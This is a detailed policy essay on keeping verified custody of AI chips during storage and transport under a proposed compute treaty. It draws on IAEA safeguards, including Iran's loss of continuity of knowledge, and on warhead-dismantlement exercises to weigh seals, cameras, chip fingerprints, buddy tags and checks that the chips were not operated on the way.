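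False alarms are another problem. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a threshold of three standard deviations would wrongly reject about one genuine response in 740. With one secret challenge a minute, that makes 58 false alarms in thirty days. Requiring two failures in a row would reduce the expected number to about 0.08 if the errors are independent. They may not be independent, because a change in temperature or humidity could affect many responses in succession.

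The method suits a closed store better than a working warehouse, because a passing forklift would look like an intrusion. The packed shipment also takes up about 30 times the volume of the test container, and nobody has shown that the system would detect one missing crate among 1,250. Foam and cardboard packaging would reflect radio waves less well than steel drums. Several small metal rooms, each with its own mirrors, would be closer to what Tobisch and colleagues tested. The method would complement cameras, since it works in the dark and covers the whole room. However, it can't show what caused a change, and like cameras, it needs electricity.

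### Three days on the road

A lorry is harder to monitor than a storage hall because almost everything around it changes. In a hall, software can ignore thousands of identical images and flag the one with a person in it, but a camera looking out from a moving lorry records a different scene every second. Vibration would also constantly set off the radio-wave method. The monitored area therefore has to shrink to the container, with seals on its doors and perhaps a camera inside, where the view should stay the same apart from the shaking.

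Lorries also lose contact when tunnels, mountains or patchy mobile coverage interrupt transmission, and an inspector can't immediately tell a tunnel from deliberate jamming. The devices on board need to keep recording and send their data later, and their batteries should last long enough for that. Finch and colleagues describe a mobile radiation detector for spent fuel that collects data for more than eight weeks without servicing. It would be useless for chips, which emit no radiation, but it shows that some sensors can run unattended for longer than the 33-day journey.

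Some stops are unavoidable. European Union rules normally limit a driver to nine hours of driving a day, so a lorry with one driver would be parked for about 45 of the 72 hours. Breakdowns, accidents and border checks add more stops. A customs officer may have a legal right to open the container, and the crew may have to move the crates to another vehicle if an axle breaks. An agreement can plan for some of this by requiring approved parking places, a second driver, and inspectors on call to witness an opening. Real accidents could still happen, and a host could stage one.

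The chips are probably most vulnerable during handovers, when one set of protections ends and another begins. If workers remove a container's seal at the warehouse gate and the cameras cover only the hall, the chips are unprotected in between. The protections should overlap, so that the warehouse cameras cover the place where the seal is removed. For spent fuel, Finch and colleagues expect transport to be so frequent that operators, rather than inspectors, will have to attach and remove the seals. Moving a country's chips into monitored facilities could create the same problem. Operators can handle the seals under camera surveillance, but trust in the seals then depends on the cameras, so the two methods are no longer independent.

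Finch and colleagues also suggest transporting spent fuel with two independent seals, onboard cameras and location reports. They warn that reporting a location creates its own security concerns. A live feed of the location of $310 million worth of chips would be useful to thieves, so the host has a legitimate reason to restrict who can see it.

### What the host may object to

A camera could reveal more than an inspector needs to know, such as the layout of a building, the routines of its guards or the names of customers on nearby equipment. In the exercise, the specialists hid sensitive work behind temporary barriers and left a gap between the barriers and the walls. Cameras at floor level watched the gap, while others near the ceiling had a deliberately narrow view. The inspecting side could see whether anyone approached the boundary but not what happened inside it. Limiting what cameras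 reveal is easier with stored chips, because the host can put them in an otherwise empty hall.

Baker expects users of AI chips to worry about exposing data and software to spies and saboteurs, but thinks secure, privacy-preserving inspection methods could largely address this, though developers still have to produce them. Nuclear states accepted comparable intrusions. Nearly all disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union also shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The comparison is weaker for customer data, because a fuel store doesn't contain records belonging to thousands of outside companies. For chips in transit, the host can remove most of the risk by taking the drives out of the servers before inspectors seal the crates, and a camera can't read data from a server that is switched off inside a metal box.

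Hosts may also want to check footage before it leaves the building. In the exercise, the two sides made two copies under joint control. The inspecting side's copy stayed sealed while the host reviewed the other, and an agreed procedure allowed the host to redact sensitive material. But a host could also redact the minutes in which someone opened a container. To guard against this, the camera could divide each image into small tiles and sign each tile separately. The host could then black out a customer's name without invalidating the rest of the image, and the agreement could forbid blacking out a container door.

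The host also can't review footage first if the camera sends it live. As a compromise, the camera could immediately send the inspector a short digital summary of each image, and the host could release the image itself within a few days. The summary would reveal nothing useful about the scene, but it would let the inspector detect any later change to the image. If the host refused to release an image, the inspector would know which minute was missing. The inspector would discover an intrusion a few days late, which is still much better than waiting until day 33.

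Cameras at an entrance also record faces, which raised privacy concerns for both sides' staff in the exercise. Blurring the faces would usually be acceptable for custody, since the inspector mainly needs to know that someone entered and what they carried out.

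## What can be recovered after continuity is lost

Seals break, cameras lose power and records get lost even when nobody is cheating. An agreement therefore needs rules for what inspectors may conclude when their evidence fails. The rules have to distinguish between a broken seal, a gap in the record and a missing item.

If a seal is broken, the inspector can no longer rule out that someone opened the crate. But a forklift may have hit the crate, or a customs officer may have cut the wire, and all the chips may still be inside. The IAEA expects such incidents and wants to be told by the fastest means available when someone breaks a seal inadvertently or in an emergency.

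A gap in the record creates the same doubt about a period of time, so its length matters. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything ready would need 7 to 10 days to turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components, but 3 to 12 months if it started from low-enriched uranium. A two-week gap is therefore much more serious for the metal than for low-enriched uranium. With chips, the amount of hardware matters too. In six hours, 10,000 H100s could do about a fifth of the computing for a prohibited training run, but eight would do less than 0.02 per cent.

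Only a missing item is evidence of diversion by itself. After a broken seal or a gap in continuity, inspectors can only report that they could not confirm that all is well. The IAEA's definition of diversion includes removing nuclear material "for purposes unknown", so inspectors don't have to find out what the state did with it. A missing chip may still turn out to be a clerical error or a theft by outsiders, but the host should have to show this.

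### Ways to rebuild the evidence

Inspectors can try to repair a loss with four activities that are already part of the IAEA's normal work:

1. They examine the surveillance data that survived, such as a second camera's images or an electronic seal's log.
2. They measure the items again.
3. They take a new inventory of everything at the site.
4. They reconstruct what should be there from the operator's records.

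Meanwhile, they can "freeze" unverified material behind new seals and cameras so that the doubt doesn't grow.

Only surveillance data gives inspectors independent evidence of what happened during the gap. Measurements and inventories show only what is there now. Operating records cover the past, but the host wrote them, and the IAEA lists falsifying records among the ways a state might conceal a diversion. It also lists borrowing material from another site for the length of an inspection, so a new inventory may have to cover several sites at once.

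### Iran's centrifuges

Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted extra monitoring and limits on its nuclear programme. IAEA cameras and seals covered the equipment that made parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran abandoned its commitments in stages, ending the extra monitoring in February 2021. In June 2022 it removed all the monitoring equipment installed under the agreement.

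As a result, the IAEA lost continuity of knowledge that "it will not be possible to restore", according to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The loss covered the production and current inventory of centrifuges, two of their main parts (rotors and bellows), heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. In an earlier report, from May 2025, the IAEA (2025) had attributed the loss to more than four years without this monitoring.

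Inspectors could still count centrifuges at the plants they visited. Before June 2025, three declared enrichment plants held more than 20,000. But the inspectors had no independent figure for how many Iran had made, so they couldn't tell whether there were more elsewhere. A new inventory would not solve this, since it would cover only the machines Iran chose to show. Diplomats expected any new deal to require the IAEA to establish a "baseline", a full picture of the programme with as many gaps filled as possible, according to The Star's *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025). A baseline would give later inspections a starting point, but it would probably miss any centrifuges that Iran had already hidden.

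A register of chips has the same weakness. If inspectors don't know how many chips a factory made during a gap, they can't learn the total later by reading the chips they can find. They know the total for the example shipment because they enrolled 10,000 chips before departure.

### Iran's uranium

Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of June to withdraw its inspectors. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

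The IAEA could reconstruct Iran's uranium stockpile fairly well because its inspectors already knew the enrichment plants and had been at two of them in the three days before the first attack. It combined Iran's declarations, its own checks up to 12 June, and estimates based on the plants' past operation. From these it estimated 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) adds that inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. The other 8 kg would contain less than 5 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb, and the agency's threshold for a possible bomb is 25 kg.

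It does not work for the period after 13 June. On that day, Iran's foreign minister wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, replied that Iran must declare any transfer. The MIRI draft's emergency clause anticipates this situation for chips, where a state moves them first and reports afterward. But Iran has not reported on the bombed sites.

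Satellite images only partly fill the gap. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* reports that in November 2025 the IAEA still assessed that the stockpiles had not left their sites. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 per cent. The images could not show what the vehicles carried. By June the agency could give no information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts".

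Even so, the IAEA has described this loss differently from the loss over centrifuges. It said the uranium problem "urgently needs to be addressed", not that it was beyond repair, probably because inspectors could still weigh the uranium, measure its enrichment and compare the result with the June 2025 estimate. A close match would remove much of the doubt, though it would not rule out newly enriched uranium from centrifuges that nobody has counted. A shortfall would be harder to interpret, because the bombing may have destroyed or buried some of the material.

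Inspectors never established continuity at Iran's fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. According to the agency's confidential report of 13 November 2026, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

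### What the IAEA concluded

The November 2026 report calls the lack of information about Iran's uranium, and of access to verify it, "a matter of serious proliferation concern". By then the highly enriched uranium had gone unverified for 17 months. The IAEA estimates that a state with the necessary facilities could turn pure compounds of such uranium into bomb components in one to three weeks.

Inspectors returned to many undamaged Iranian facilities in late 2025, as the IAEA (2025) reported that November, but not to the bombed ones. Since the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the country is under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The IAEA says it could resume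 inspections at short notice and has encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures".

The IAEA cannot verify that Iran has not diverted the uranium, according to four Western governments in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), but it has not concluded that Iran did. That is the right conclusion to draw from a gap. A host that refuses to close the gap can face consequences even without a finding of diversion. On 9 September 2026 the agency's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its safeguards obligations (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)).

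An agreement on chips could likewise make refusing re-verification a breach, so inspectors would not have to prove diversion first. But finding a breach may not lead to enforcement. The Arms Control Association thinks Security Council action is unlikely because Russia and China, which both have vetoes, opposed the decision.

The Iranian case also shows why the technical response to a gap should not depend on who caused it. Iran chose to remove the equipment in 2022, whereas the gap in 2025 began with an attack by other states. Blame is relevant to any penalty, but inspectors know equally little about what happened during either gap.

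### If inspectors can identify every chip on arrival

Chips are easier to re-verify than uranium in one respect, because each chip is a distinct object. An inspector can re-establish which chip it is and where it is now by reading its unclonable fingerprint again. Past use is harder to recover. Further enrichment changes uranium's composition, which inspectors can measure, but they have no comparably reliable test for whether a chip ran for a month.

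Custody is expensive and hosts may resent it. Inspectors could instead fingerprint all 10,000 chips before departure and again on arrival, and let the host move them unwatched, however it likes. Whether this is good enough depends on the assumptions behind it.

Premise 1 (the chip that left was the declared one) doesn't depend on the journey, because enrolment has to establish it beforehand.

Premise 2 (the same chip arrived) is secure only if nobody can forge the fingerprint or separate it from the die. Nobody has shown that stored keys or timing fingerprints meet that standard against a state adversary. The argument therefore depends on technology that inspectors don't yet have. A month without monitoring also gives the host more time to attempt a forgery.

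The argument is strongest for premise 5 (none is missing). A seal can show that someone opened a crate, but a full set of readings shows exactly which chips are absent. It also exposes borrowed chips, because a chip from another declared site would already be registered there and an undeclared one would not be on the register at all. But inspectors discover a loss only on arrival.

Identifying a chip provides very little evidence for premise 3 (nobody altered the chip). An altered chip is still the same chip, just as the routers that the NSA intercepted were still the same routers, and a fingerprint of the die does not reveal an extra device on the board beside it. The receiving facility can undo some alterations without finding them, for example by reinstalling firmware and replacing network cards, but it cannot replace a copied key that is fused into the die.

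For premise 4 (nobody operated the chip on the way), identification gives no help at all.

The argument is therefore nearly right for chips that will be destroyed, where premises 3 and 4 matter much less, provided that inspectors can fingerprint broken chips. For chips that will go back into use, it fails on two of the five premises. A host that wants cheaper custody has a better case for dropping the cameras than the seals, because an unopened crate supports both premises that identification does not support.

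### One crate with a broken seal

If the example shipment arrives with 1,249 intact crate seals and one broken one, the eight chips in the crate with the broken seal are worth about $250,000, or 0.08 per cent of the shipment. Inspectors can afford to reject that crate if they remain unsure about it. Deciding whether to trust the other 9,992 chips is harder.

When inspectors find a crate with a damaged seal, they photograph both in place, then quarantine the crate in a locked, empty room under camera. Nobody opens it or connects power. They also hold the other crates from the same shipping container, about 90 in all. The host has a fixed time, perhaps two days, to explain the damage. Meanwhile, inspectors check the container's electronic seal and the warehouse footage. If both records are complete and show no opening, the crate seal probably broke inside the closed container.

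**Identification.** Inspectors open the crate, photograph the inside of the server and copy any logs before switching it on, because starting it could overwrite evidence. They then test all eight chips in a shielded room on their own equipment. They shouldn't make an accusation based on one mismatch. If 1.2 per cent of single readings are wrong, as in Tee and Happel's timing experiment, testing eight genuine chips once each would give at least one wrong reading about 9 per cent of the time. Inspectors should repeat the test and treat a chip as missing if it still doesn't match.

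**Teardown of a sample.** If all eight chips match but the records can't rule out an opening, inspectors send two modules to a laboratory, which takes them apart and compares them with a module from an intact crate. This costs about $62,000 in hardware. If someone altered all eight chips in a way the laboratory can recognise, two are enough to reveal it. If someone altered only one, the sample has a 25 per cent chance of including it. A clean result therefore can't clear the other six, and no teardown can show that nobody copied a key. A teardown is mainly useful as a warning about the rest of the shipment.

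**Acceptance or rejection.** The table gives a possible rule for a shipment going into use.

| Finding | The crate with the broken seal | The other 1,249 crates |
|---|---|---|
| All eight chips match, and complete records show no opening | Accept | Accept if their seals are intact |
| All eight match, but someone opened the container or the records have a gap | Reject for monitored use, even if the teardown is clean | Identify every chip in the same container and send a random sample of seals from the others to a laboratory |
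| The teardown reveals an alteration | Reject and keep as evidence | Keep all out of use until inspectors have identified every chip and torn down samples from every container |
| A chip is missing or is not the enrolled one | Treat as diversion until the host accounts for it | Keep all out of use until inspectors have identified every chip |

At half an hour per server, identifying the chips in one container would take about 45 hours of work, and the whole shipment would take 625 hours, or about 20 working days for four inspectors. This is slow but feasible, and avoiding it gives an honest host a reason to protect its seals.

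When inspectors reject a crate, they should revoke the keys of all eight chips and let the host send the chips for destruction with full credit. They can't recover premise 4 for this crate, but they can estimate the most computing the chips could have done. Even if all eight ran for the full 33 days, they would have done only about 2 per cent of the computing in a prohibited training run. It would take 46 crates to reach the limit in that time.

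If the shipment will be destroyed anyway, the teardown is unnecessary. Once inspectors have identified all eight chips and confirmed that their memory is present, the crate can go to the shredder with the others.

The number of broken seals matters too. If accidents break one crate seal in a thousand, a shipment of 1,250 crates would have five or more broken seals less than 1 per cent of the time. Inspectors who find five could therefore stop trusting the intact seals and identify every chip, though they would have to allow for accidents that break several seals at once, such as a dropped container. They should also investigate every broken seal when there are fewer than five. Otherwise a host could open four crates in every shipment and take a few chips each time. The IAEA calls this tactic protracted diversion when a state uses it to take nuclear material.

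## Custody of items the inspector may not examine

After a gap in custody, an inspector can regain much of the lost confidence in AI chips by examining them again, but a warhead inspector can't do the same because the weapon's design is secret. The owner keeps it secret for national security, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to help others build such weapons. During dismantlement, the inspector therefore has to follow a closed container from room to room and conclude that a warhead went in and its parts came out, without examining either closely.

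No arms control treaty has yet required a chain of custody for items the inspector may not examine, but governments have studied the problem since the 1960s. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019), a history of British research on the subject, describes an early American trial called Field Test 34. The trial found that inspectors would almost certainly have to learn something about a weapon's design to be confident that they were watching a genuine weapon being dismantled, and that tampering with equipment was a real risk. The New START treaty largely avoided the problem because its inspectors used simple radiation detectors only to confirm that a radiation source was absent.

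Researchers have worked on two ways to limit what inspectors learn. Under managed access, the host admits people without security clearance to a sensitive site on agreed terms. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) list typical measures, including escorts, searches, covers over equipment, and numbered notepads that the host checks before inspectors leave. An information barrier limits what measurements reveal by comparing an instrument's data with an agreed criterion and showing only whether the item passed.

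### Equipment that both sides have to trust

Any device used on a warhead must be both certified and authenticated. Certification assures the host that the device leaks no secrets and is safe to use, for example near explosives, while authentication assures the inspector that it reports truthfully. If either side builds the device alone, the other has reason to doubt it. Plant considers this a harder problem than detecting plutonium.

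An information barrier makes authentication harder because a green light gives the inspector almost nothing to check. A box containing only a green bulb and a battery would produce the same light.

One remedy is to design the device together. From 2007, British and Norwegian laboratories developed an information barrier in a programme called the UK-Norway Initiative. It works as follows:

1. A detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming from a closed container.
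2. Software checks whether they match the declared material.
3. A green light shows a match and a red light shows none.
4. The device deletes the data.

Each country built a prototype from ordinary commercial components that both sides could inspect. A later version checked whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeded a threshold without revealing the ratio itself. The team then published the full design and software so outsiders can look for flaws, but publication doesn't establish that a particular unit matches the design.

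Random selection helps with that. Suppose the host supplies *N* units and has secretly altered *m* of them. The inspector picks one at random for use and *k* others to take apart. The host succeeds only if the unit in use is altered and all the dismantled ones are clean:

*P(success) = (m/N) × C(N − m, k) / C(N − 1, k)*

Here *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With ten units and one teardown, the host does best by altering five, which succeeds 28 per cent of the time. Three teardowns reduce its best chance to 13 per cent. Tearing down all nine spare units still leaves a 10 per cent chance, because the host can alter a single unit and hope that the inspector picks it for use. Beyond a few teardowns, a larger batch therefore helps more than more teardowns. The method also works when the inspector supplies the batch and the host searches it for hidden transmitters.

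This calculation assumes that a teardown would reveal any alteration and that nobody can alter the chosen unit between selection and use, so the equipment needs its own chain of custody. In the British and Norwegian design, the host can replace any module before use and give the old one to the inspector to check. After use, however, the inspector could examine every module except the one that processed the data and determined whether the result was red or green, because that module might still contain secrets.

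Simple or old components leave fewer places to hide anything. Researchers at Princeton University built an information barrier around the 6502, a processor from 1975 with a few thousand transistors. The 6502 is unlikely to have been sabotaged in 1975 to cheat on a later treaty. It is fast enough to compare radiation measurements, but it would be far too slow to test an H100 at full speed.

### Rehearsals with a mock warhead

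In June 2009 the UK-Norway Initiative rehearsed dismantling a nuclear weapon at a site in Norway. The two countries swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed state and Britain sending the inspectors. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

The host supplied all the equipment in the secure area, and its staff took the measurements and applied the seals while the inspectors watched. To prevent the host from swapping seals, the inspectors added glitter in adhesive to each one, much like a reflective particle tag, and later compared photographs of the glitter on their own computers. The information barrier gave the expected result all four times, and the inspectors reported with high confidence that the chain of custody was unbroken.

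That confidence seems too high. Nobody authenticated the host's equipment during the exercise, and participants identified several points where the host might have diverted material. Inspectors sometimes outnumbered the host's staff, so some could have taken measurements unsupervised, which would worry a real host.

Checking rooms for hidden radioactive material and applying and checking the many seals took the most time. Some seals began to peel off painted walls. The inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal to their satisfaction, which is another reason to seal the shipping container and treat the lorry carrying it as untrusted.

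The exercise also left unsolved what Norway and the United Kingdom call the initialisation problem. The inspectors could follow the object they were given, but could not confirm that it had been a bomb of the declared type at the start. The equivalent problem for chips is confirming premise 1 (the chip that left was the declared one).

A second rehearsal, in Britain in December 2010, went worse. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the organisers told the British hosts to put security first and to respond to requests but volunteer nothing. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made, so the Norwegian inspectors could not identify possible diversion routes or judge how well a seal would protect a container. They left without a workable inspection strategy. The two governments concluded that hosts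 should ask why each piece of information is secret, because some of it, such as details of a building's physical security, could be shared in confidence if the host then changed its security arrangements.

The United States and Britain settled more of this in advance for their 2010–2011 exercise, in which specialists relied heavily on cameras. The two sides first negotiated which measurement and custody equipment to use, then agreed detailed procedures for using it (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*). According to Plant, their mock-up contained real fissile material, which made it the more realistic test.

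### LETTERPRESS

Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States formed the Quad in 2015. In October 2017, about 50 of their specialists took part in LETTERPRESS, an exercise at a former nuclear weapons base in England. According to the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018), the exercise covered the period between withdrawing a warhead from deployment and delivering it for dismantlement, including storage and transport. LETTERPRESS is therefore the closest of these exercises to the example shipment.

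The inspectors used a device that records an object's radiation pattern as a template and later reports only whether another object matches it. They made the template from a mock bomb that the host presented as part of its active arsenal, and compared it with the bombs declared for dismantlement. A match showed that two objects were of the same type but not that the first was a real bomb, so the inspectors also used the British and Norwegian information barrier to check for the declared kind of plutonium. They then tagged and sealed the bombs for the journey and measured them again on arrival.

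The planners had considered a simpler approach, which was to record a template of each bomb before departure and check that the bomb matched it on arrival. The host would not have to declare anything about the design, and nobody would have to guard a template for years. Enrolling a chip before a journey works the same way.

Reviewing the custody data was slow. To check ordinary seals, the inspectors photographed them, moved the memory card out of the secure area in a tamper-evident container and compared the images by eye. They could check the electronic seals on the spot because cryptographic keys protected the data. After the exercise, nearly all the players said that chain of custody was important and that they had found it frustrating.

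The LETTERPRESS exercise is weaker evidence on whether the equipment could be trusted, because the organisers left out authentication and the video cameras were imaginary. Plant also notes that the Quad had published no detailed report by 2019. In a later exercise, the Quad practised continuous monitoring of facilities as well as individual inspection visits, according to Norway's radiation safety authority, DSA (2024).

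### An honest mistake at Jülich

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), which the United States launched in 2015, involves many more countries. It held five exercises and demonstrations in its second phase, in 2018 and 2019. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, the conclusion was that multilateral verification of dismantlement is possible but challenging. In an earlier walkthrough of the main steps, IPNDV participants had judged that existing tags, seals, information barriers and procedures offered a way forward. These are expert opinions, and a later failed exercise is more informative about custody.

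Germany and France ran that exercise, NuDiVe 2022, at a research centre in Jülich with experts from 11 countries. According to the German Federal Foreign Office and French Ministry of Europe and Foreign Affairs' *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, the trouble began just after the simulated dismantlement, when a container holding the stand-in for plutonium was still unsealed:

1. The procedure was to seal this container first, in the dismantlement room. The teams agreed to deal with the other containers first.
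2. The hosts mistakenly thought that they needed a terminal in another room to apply the electronic seal. They suggested moving the container there, and the inspectors present agreed without asking their team leader.
3. Nobody had checked the second room for hidden sources or diversion routes. Only one inspector watched the sealing, among several hosts, and one of the two cameras failed for a few minutes.
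4. The seal's terminal also failed, so technical staff brought in a back-up that nobody had declared authenticated.

The inspectors decided that they could not confirm that nothing was diverted during the dismantlement. The hosts were confident that nothing could have been diverted, and they may well have been right, but because of a misunderstanding they could no longer prove it.

The inspectors did not want to rely fully even on their colleagues' accounts, because an inspector might have been distracted, coerced or bribed. The evaluators said at least two inspectors should always be present. They also criticised the heavy use of adhesive seals without a proper strategy, which took a lot of time. The organisers concluded that training should concentrate on moving and sealing the key containers. Inspectors can repeat a room check that goes wrong, but they can't make up for a period when nobody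 watched an unsealed container.

NuDiVe doesn't show how often trained inspectors would fail, because the pandemic had prevented the teams from meeting beforehand and several participants were new to verification. But the mistake was ordinary, and a similar one could easily happen in a busy warehouse.

### Counting with buddy tags

A warhead's owner may refuse to have a tag attached to it, because the tag might affect safety or reveal where the weapon has been. In the early 1990s Sandia National Laboratories proposed the "buddy tag", which stays near the item but never touches it. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, built a modern prototype. An agreement would use buddy tags like this:

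1. The inspector gives the host exactly one tag for each declared item.
2. The host keeps one tag near each item. Any tag can go with any item.
3. The inspector announces a short-notice inspection of one site. The host stops traffic in and out and switches on the tags there.
4. On arrival, the inspector checks that the tags are genuine and have not moved, then counts tags and items.
5. If there are more items than tags, the host has broken the limit.

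The motion sensor prevents the host from borrowing tags from another site after the announcement. The design must flag movements of more than a metre and ignore those under 75 centimetres. One reviewer asked whether satellite positioning accurate to a few metres would be enough, since another site would be many kilometres away.

With buddy tags, an inspector can check a national limit without counting everything in the country at once. If a host kept untagged items at five of its 100 declared sites, an inspector who visited ten sites at random would have a 42 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the five. The host could avoid this risk by keeping the items at secret sites, but would then have to maintain and guard those sites.

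The best-known objection to buddy tags is that a host could put a mock-up beside the tag and hide the real item. DeLand and colleagues suggest sealing the containers or measuring a random sample, but either method gives up some of the privacy that the tags offer. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case would pass a buddy-tag count if they looked real.

Buddy tags work well for checking that a host has no more items than it declared, but an inspector tracking a shipment needs to check that none are missing. The inspector of the example shipment already knows that 1,250 crates should arrive and can count them without tags. If the host diverted three crates and three tags, the remaining crates and tags would still match in number.

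The idea is more useful for a cap on the number of chips in a country, especially if some chips are at military sites and the host wants to keep their movements private. Locking down a data centre would be less disruptive than locking down a weapons base, because the chips could keep computing. But an H100 module fits in a rucksack, so guards would have to search everyone who left. For most commercial chips, identifying the chips themselves would be simpler.

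### Which lessons carry over to chips

The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, only slightly more than the number of chips in the example shipment. This difference in scale is one of several that affect how far the warhead exercises apply to chips.

| | Warhead | AI chip | Effect on chip custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | The inspector may not open it | The inspector can open it, run it and take samples apart | Easier to prove identity |
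| Reference item | Only the host can supply one | Common models are on sale | Easier to expose dummies at enrolment |
| Radiation | Detectable unless shielded | None | Harder to find hidden items |
| Number | Thousands | Millions | Checks must take minutes, not days |
| Main secrets | Weapon design | Stored data, keys, unpublished designs | The host can remove much of the data before departure |

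The initialisation problem is much smaller for chips than for warheads. A warhead inspector has to take the host's word that the reference object is a bomb, but a chip inspector can buy an H100 from a dealer of the inspector's choice, take it apart and compare the host's chips with it. Nvidia has also already published much of the information that a warhead's owner would withhold. Inspectors can therefore know what an unmodified chip looks like, although they still can't easily detect a subtle modification.

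The lack of radiation makes other tasks harder. In the warhead exercises, inspectors could release a container as empty after measuring it from outside, and at Jülich everything that left passed between detectors able to pick up 50 grams of lightly shielded plutonium. A switched-off chip gives no comparable signal, so inspectors need to search bags, take X-rays or look inside boxes to confirm that nobody is carrying one out. Opening a box of chips is acceptable because the contents are seldom secret.

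The procedures are too slow to copy directly. The inspection at Jülich took about three days for one notional warhead. At that rate, one team would need more than ten years to inspect the example shipment's 1,250 crates.

The lesson from the unsealed container applies to packing, when inspectors have enrolled the chips but have not yet sealed them in. Each crate should therefore stay in one place, with two inspectors watching, from when the server goes in until the seal is on. At ten minutes per crate, four packing stations with two inspectors each could finish in about six and a half working days. If a seal reader fails, work at that station should stop until both sides have accepted a replacement, even if the lorry leaves late.

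The problem of finding equipment that both sides trust also carries over from warheads to chips, in a milder form. The host may worry that the inspector's computers will copy its keys or install malicious firmware during testing, while computers supplied by the host could misreport a dummy as an H100. The two sides could buy a batch of ordinary computers from a shop, install software that both have examined, and each pick some at random to take apart. Unlike a warhead's owner, the host can also let the inspector test a few chips first, then check them for damage and scrap any it no longer trusts.

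Chips need less protection from inspection than warheads do. Any rival can buy an H100 and take it apart, so looking at one reveals few trade secrets. Once the drives are removed and the power is off, little customer data remains, although small non-volatile memories on other components may keep settings or keys. But a chip that a company designs for its own data centres and never sells is more like a warhead, because the inspector can't buy a reference copy and the owner has good reason to refuse a teardown. For these chips, managed access and recording a template of each item before departure seem more appropriate than full examination.

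Shipping records can be sensitive too. The hosts in the 2009 exercise realised that information that is harmless on its own may become sensitive when combined with other information. Records of where every crate came from, what it held and where it went would show how a state distributes its computing power. The inspecting body therefore needs rules on who may see the complete set of records.

Information barriers become more important once chips are running, because their work may involve customer data or military secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where software could check sensitive computations without revealing them. They think a scheme combining it with purpose-built verification hardware in other data centres could be ready within a few years of serious effort. Such a centre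 would be a very large information barrier, and both sides would have to trust the hardware inside it. A 1975 processor would not be powerful enough to run the checks.

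## Proving that a chip was not operated on the way

The MIRI draft treaty calls what premise 4 requires "non-operation". Under Article VII, if inspectors can't tell whether a group of chips is doing something prohibited, the host must switch the chips off, and inspectors or another approved method must continually verify their non-operation. Scher and colleagues don't say what the other method would be.

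For a shipment, non-operation means that no chip executed any instructions between the last test at departure and the first test on arrival. A looser rule, such as "no training", would be harder to check, because an inspector who found that a chip had run would also have to determine what it ran.

Whether a chip was operated is a separate question from whether it was diverted or altered. A host can run a server at the declared warehouse without diverting or altering it. A driver who unloads chips at an undeclared depot has diverted them even if nobody switches them on, and someone can add a device to a circuit board while the power is off.

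### What the shipment could compute

According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, assuming that they run at half their theoretical speed. That is about 10^15 operations per second for each chip. For the example shipment:

*10,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10^23 operations per day*

This matches the 1.2 days, or about 28 hours, that the shipment would need to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations. The draft also bans further training of older models above a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which the shipment would reach in under three hours, and requires approval for any training run above 10^22, which it would reach in 17 minutes.

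Electricity is the main obstacle to operating the chips on the way. At 10.2 kilowatts each, the 1,250 servers would need almost 13 megawatts. Each of the 14 shipping containers would need about 910 kilowatts for its servers, roughly twice what a powerful lorry engine can deliver. If cooling and networking add a fifth, the total for the convoy is about 15 megawatts. Large enough generators exist, but the convoy would have to bring one for every container, plus more than 100,000 litres of diesel for the 28 hours.

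Someone would also have to unpack the servers to run them. A server running at full power in a closed crate would heat its own 130 kg by roughly one degree Celsius every six or seven seconds, so it would have to shut down within minutes. The estimate of 10^15 operations per second assumes that the chips can exchange data quickly, which requires switches and thousands of cables.

Large-scale use therefore requires a detour to a data centre or a building equipped like one. A road journey leaves hardly any time for this. A lorry with one driver is parked for about 45 hours, so 28 hours of computing would leave about 17 for unpacking, connecting, disconnecting and repacking 1,250 servers. If vehicle tracking shows that the convoy kept to its route and arrived on time, the inspector has strong evidence against large-scale use without examining any chips.

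Storage weakens this evidence because a host with more time needs fewer servers. The table shows how many servers a host would need to reach each threshold, assuming setup takes no time.

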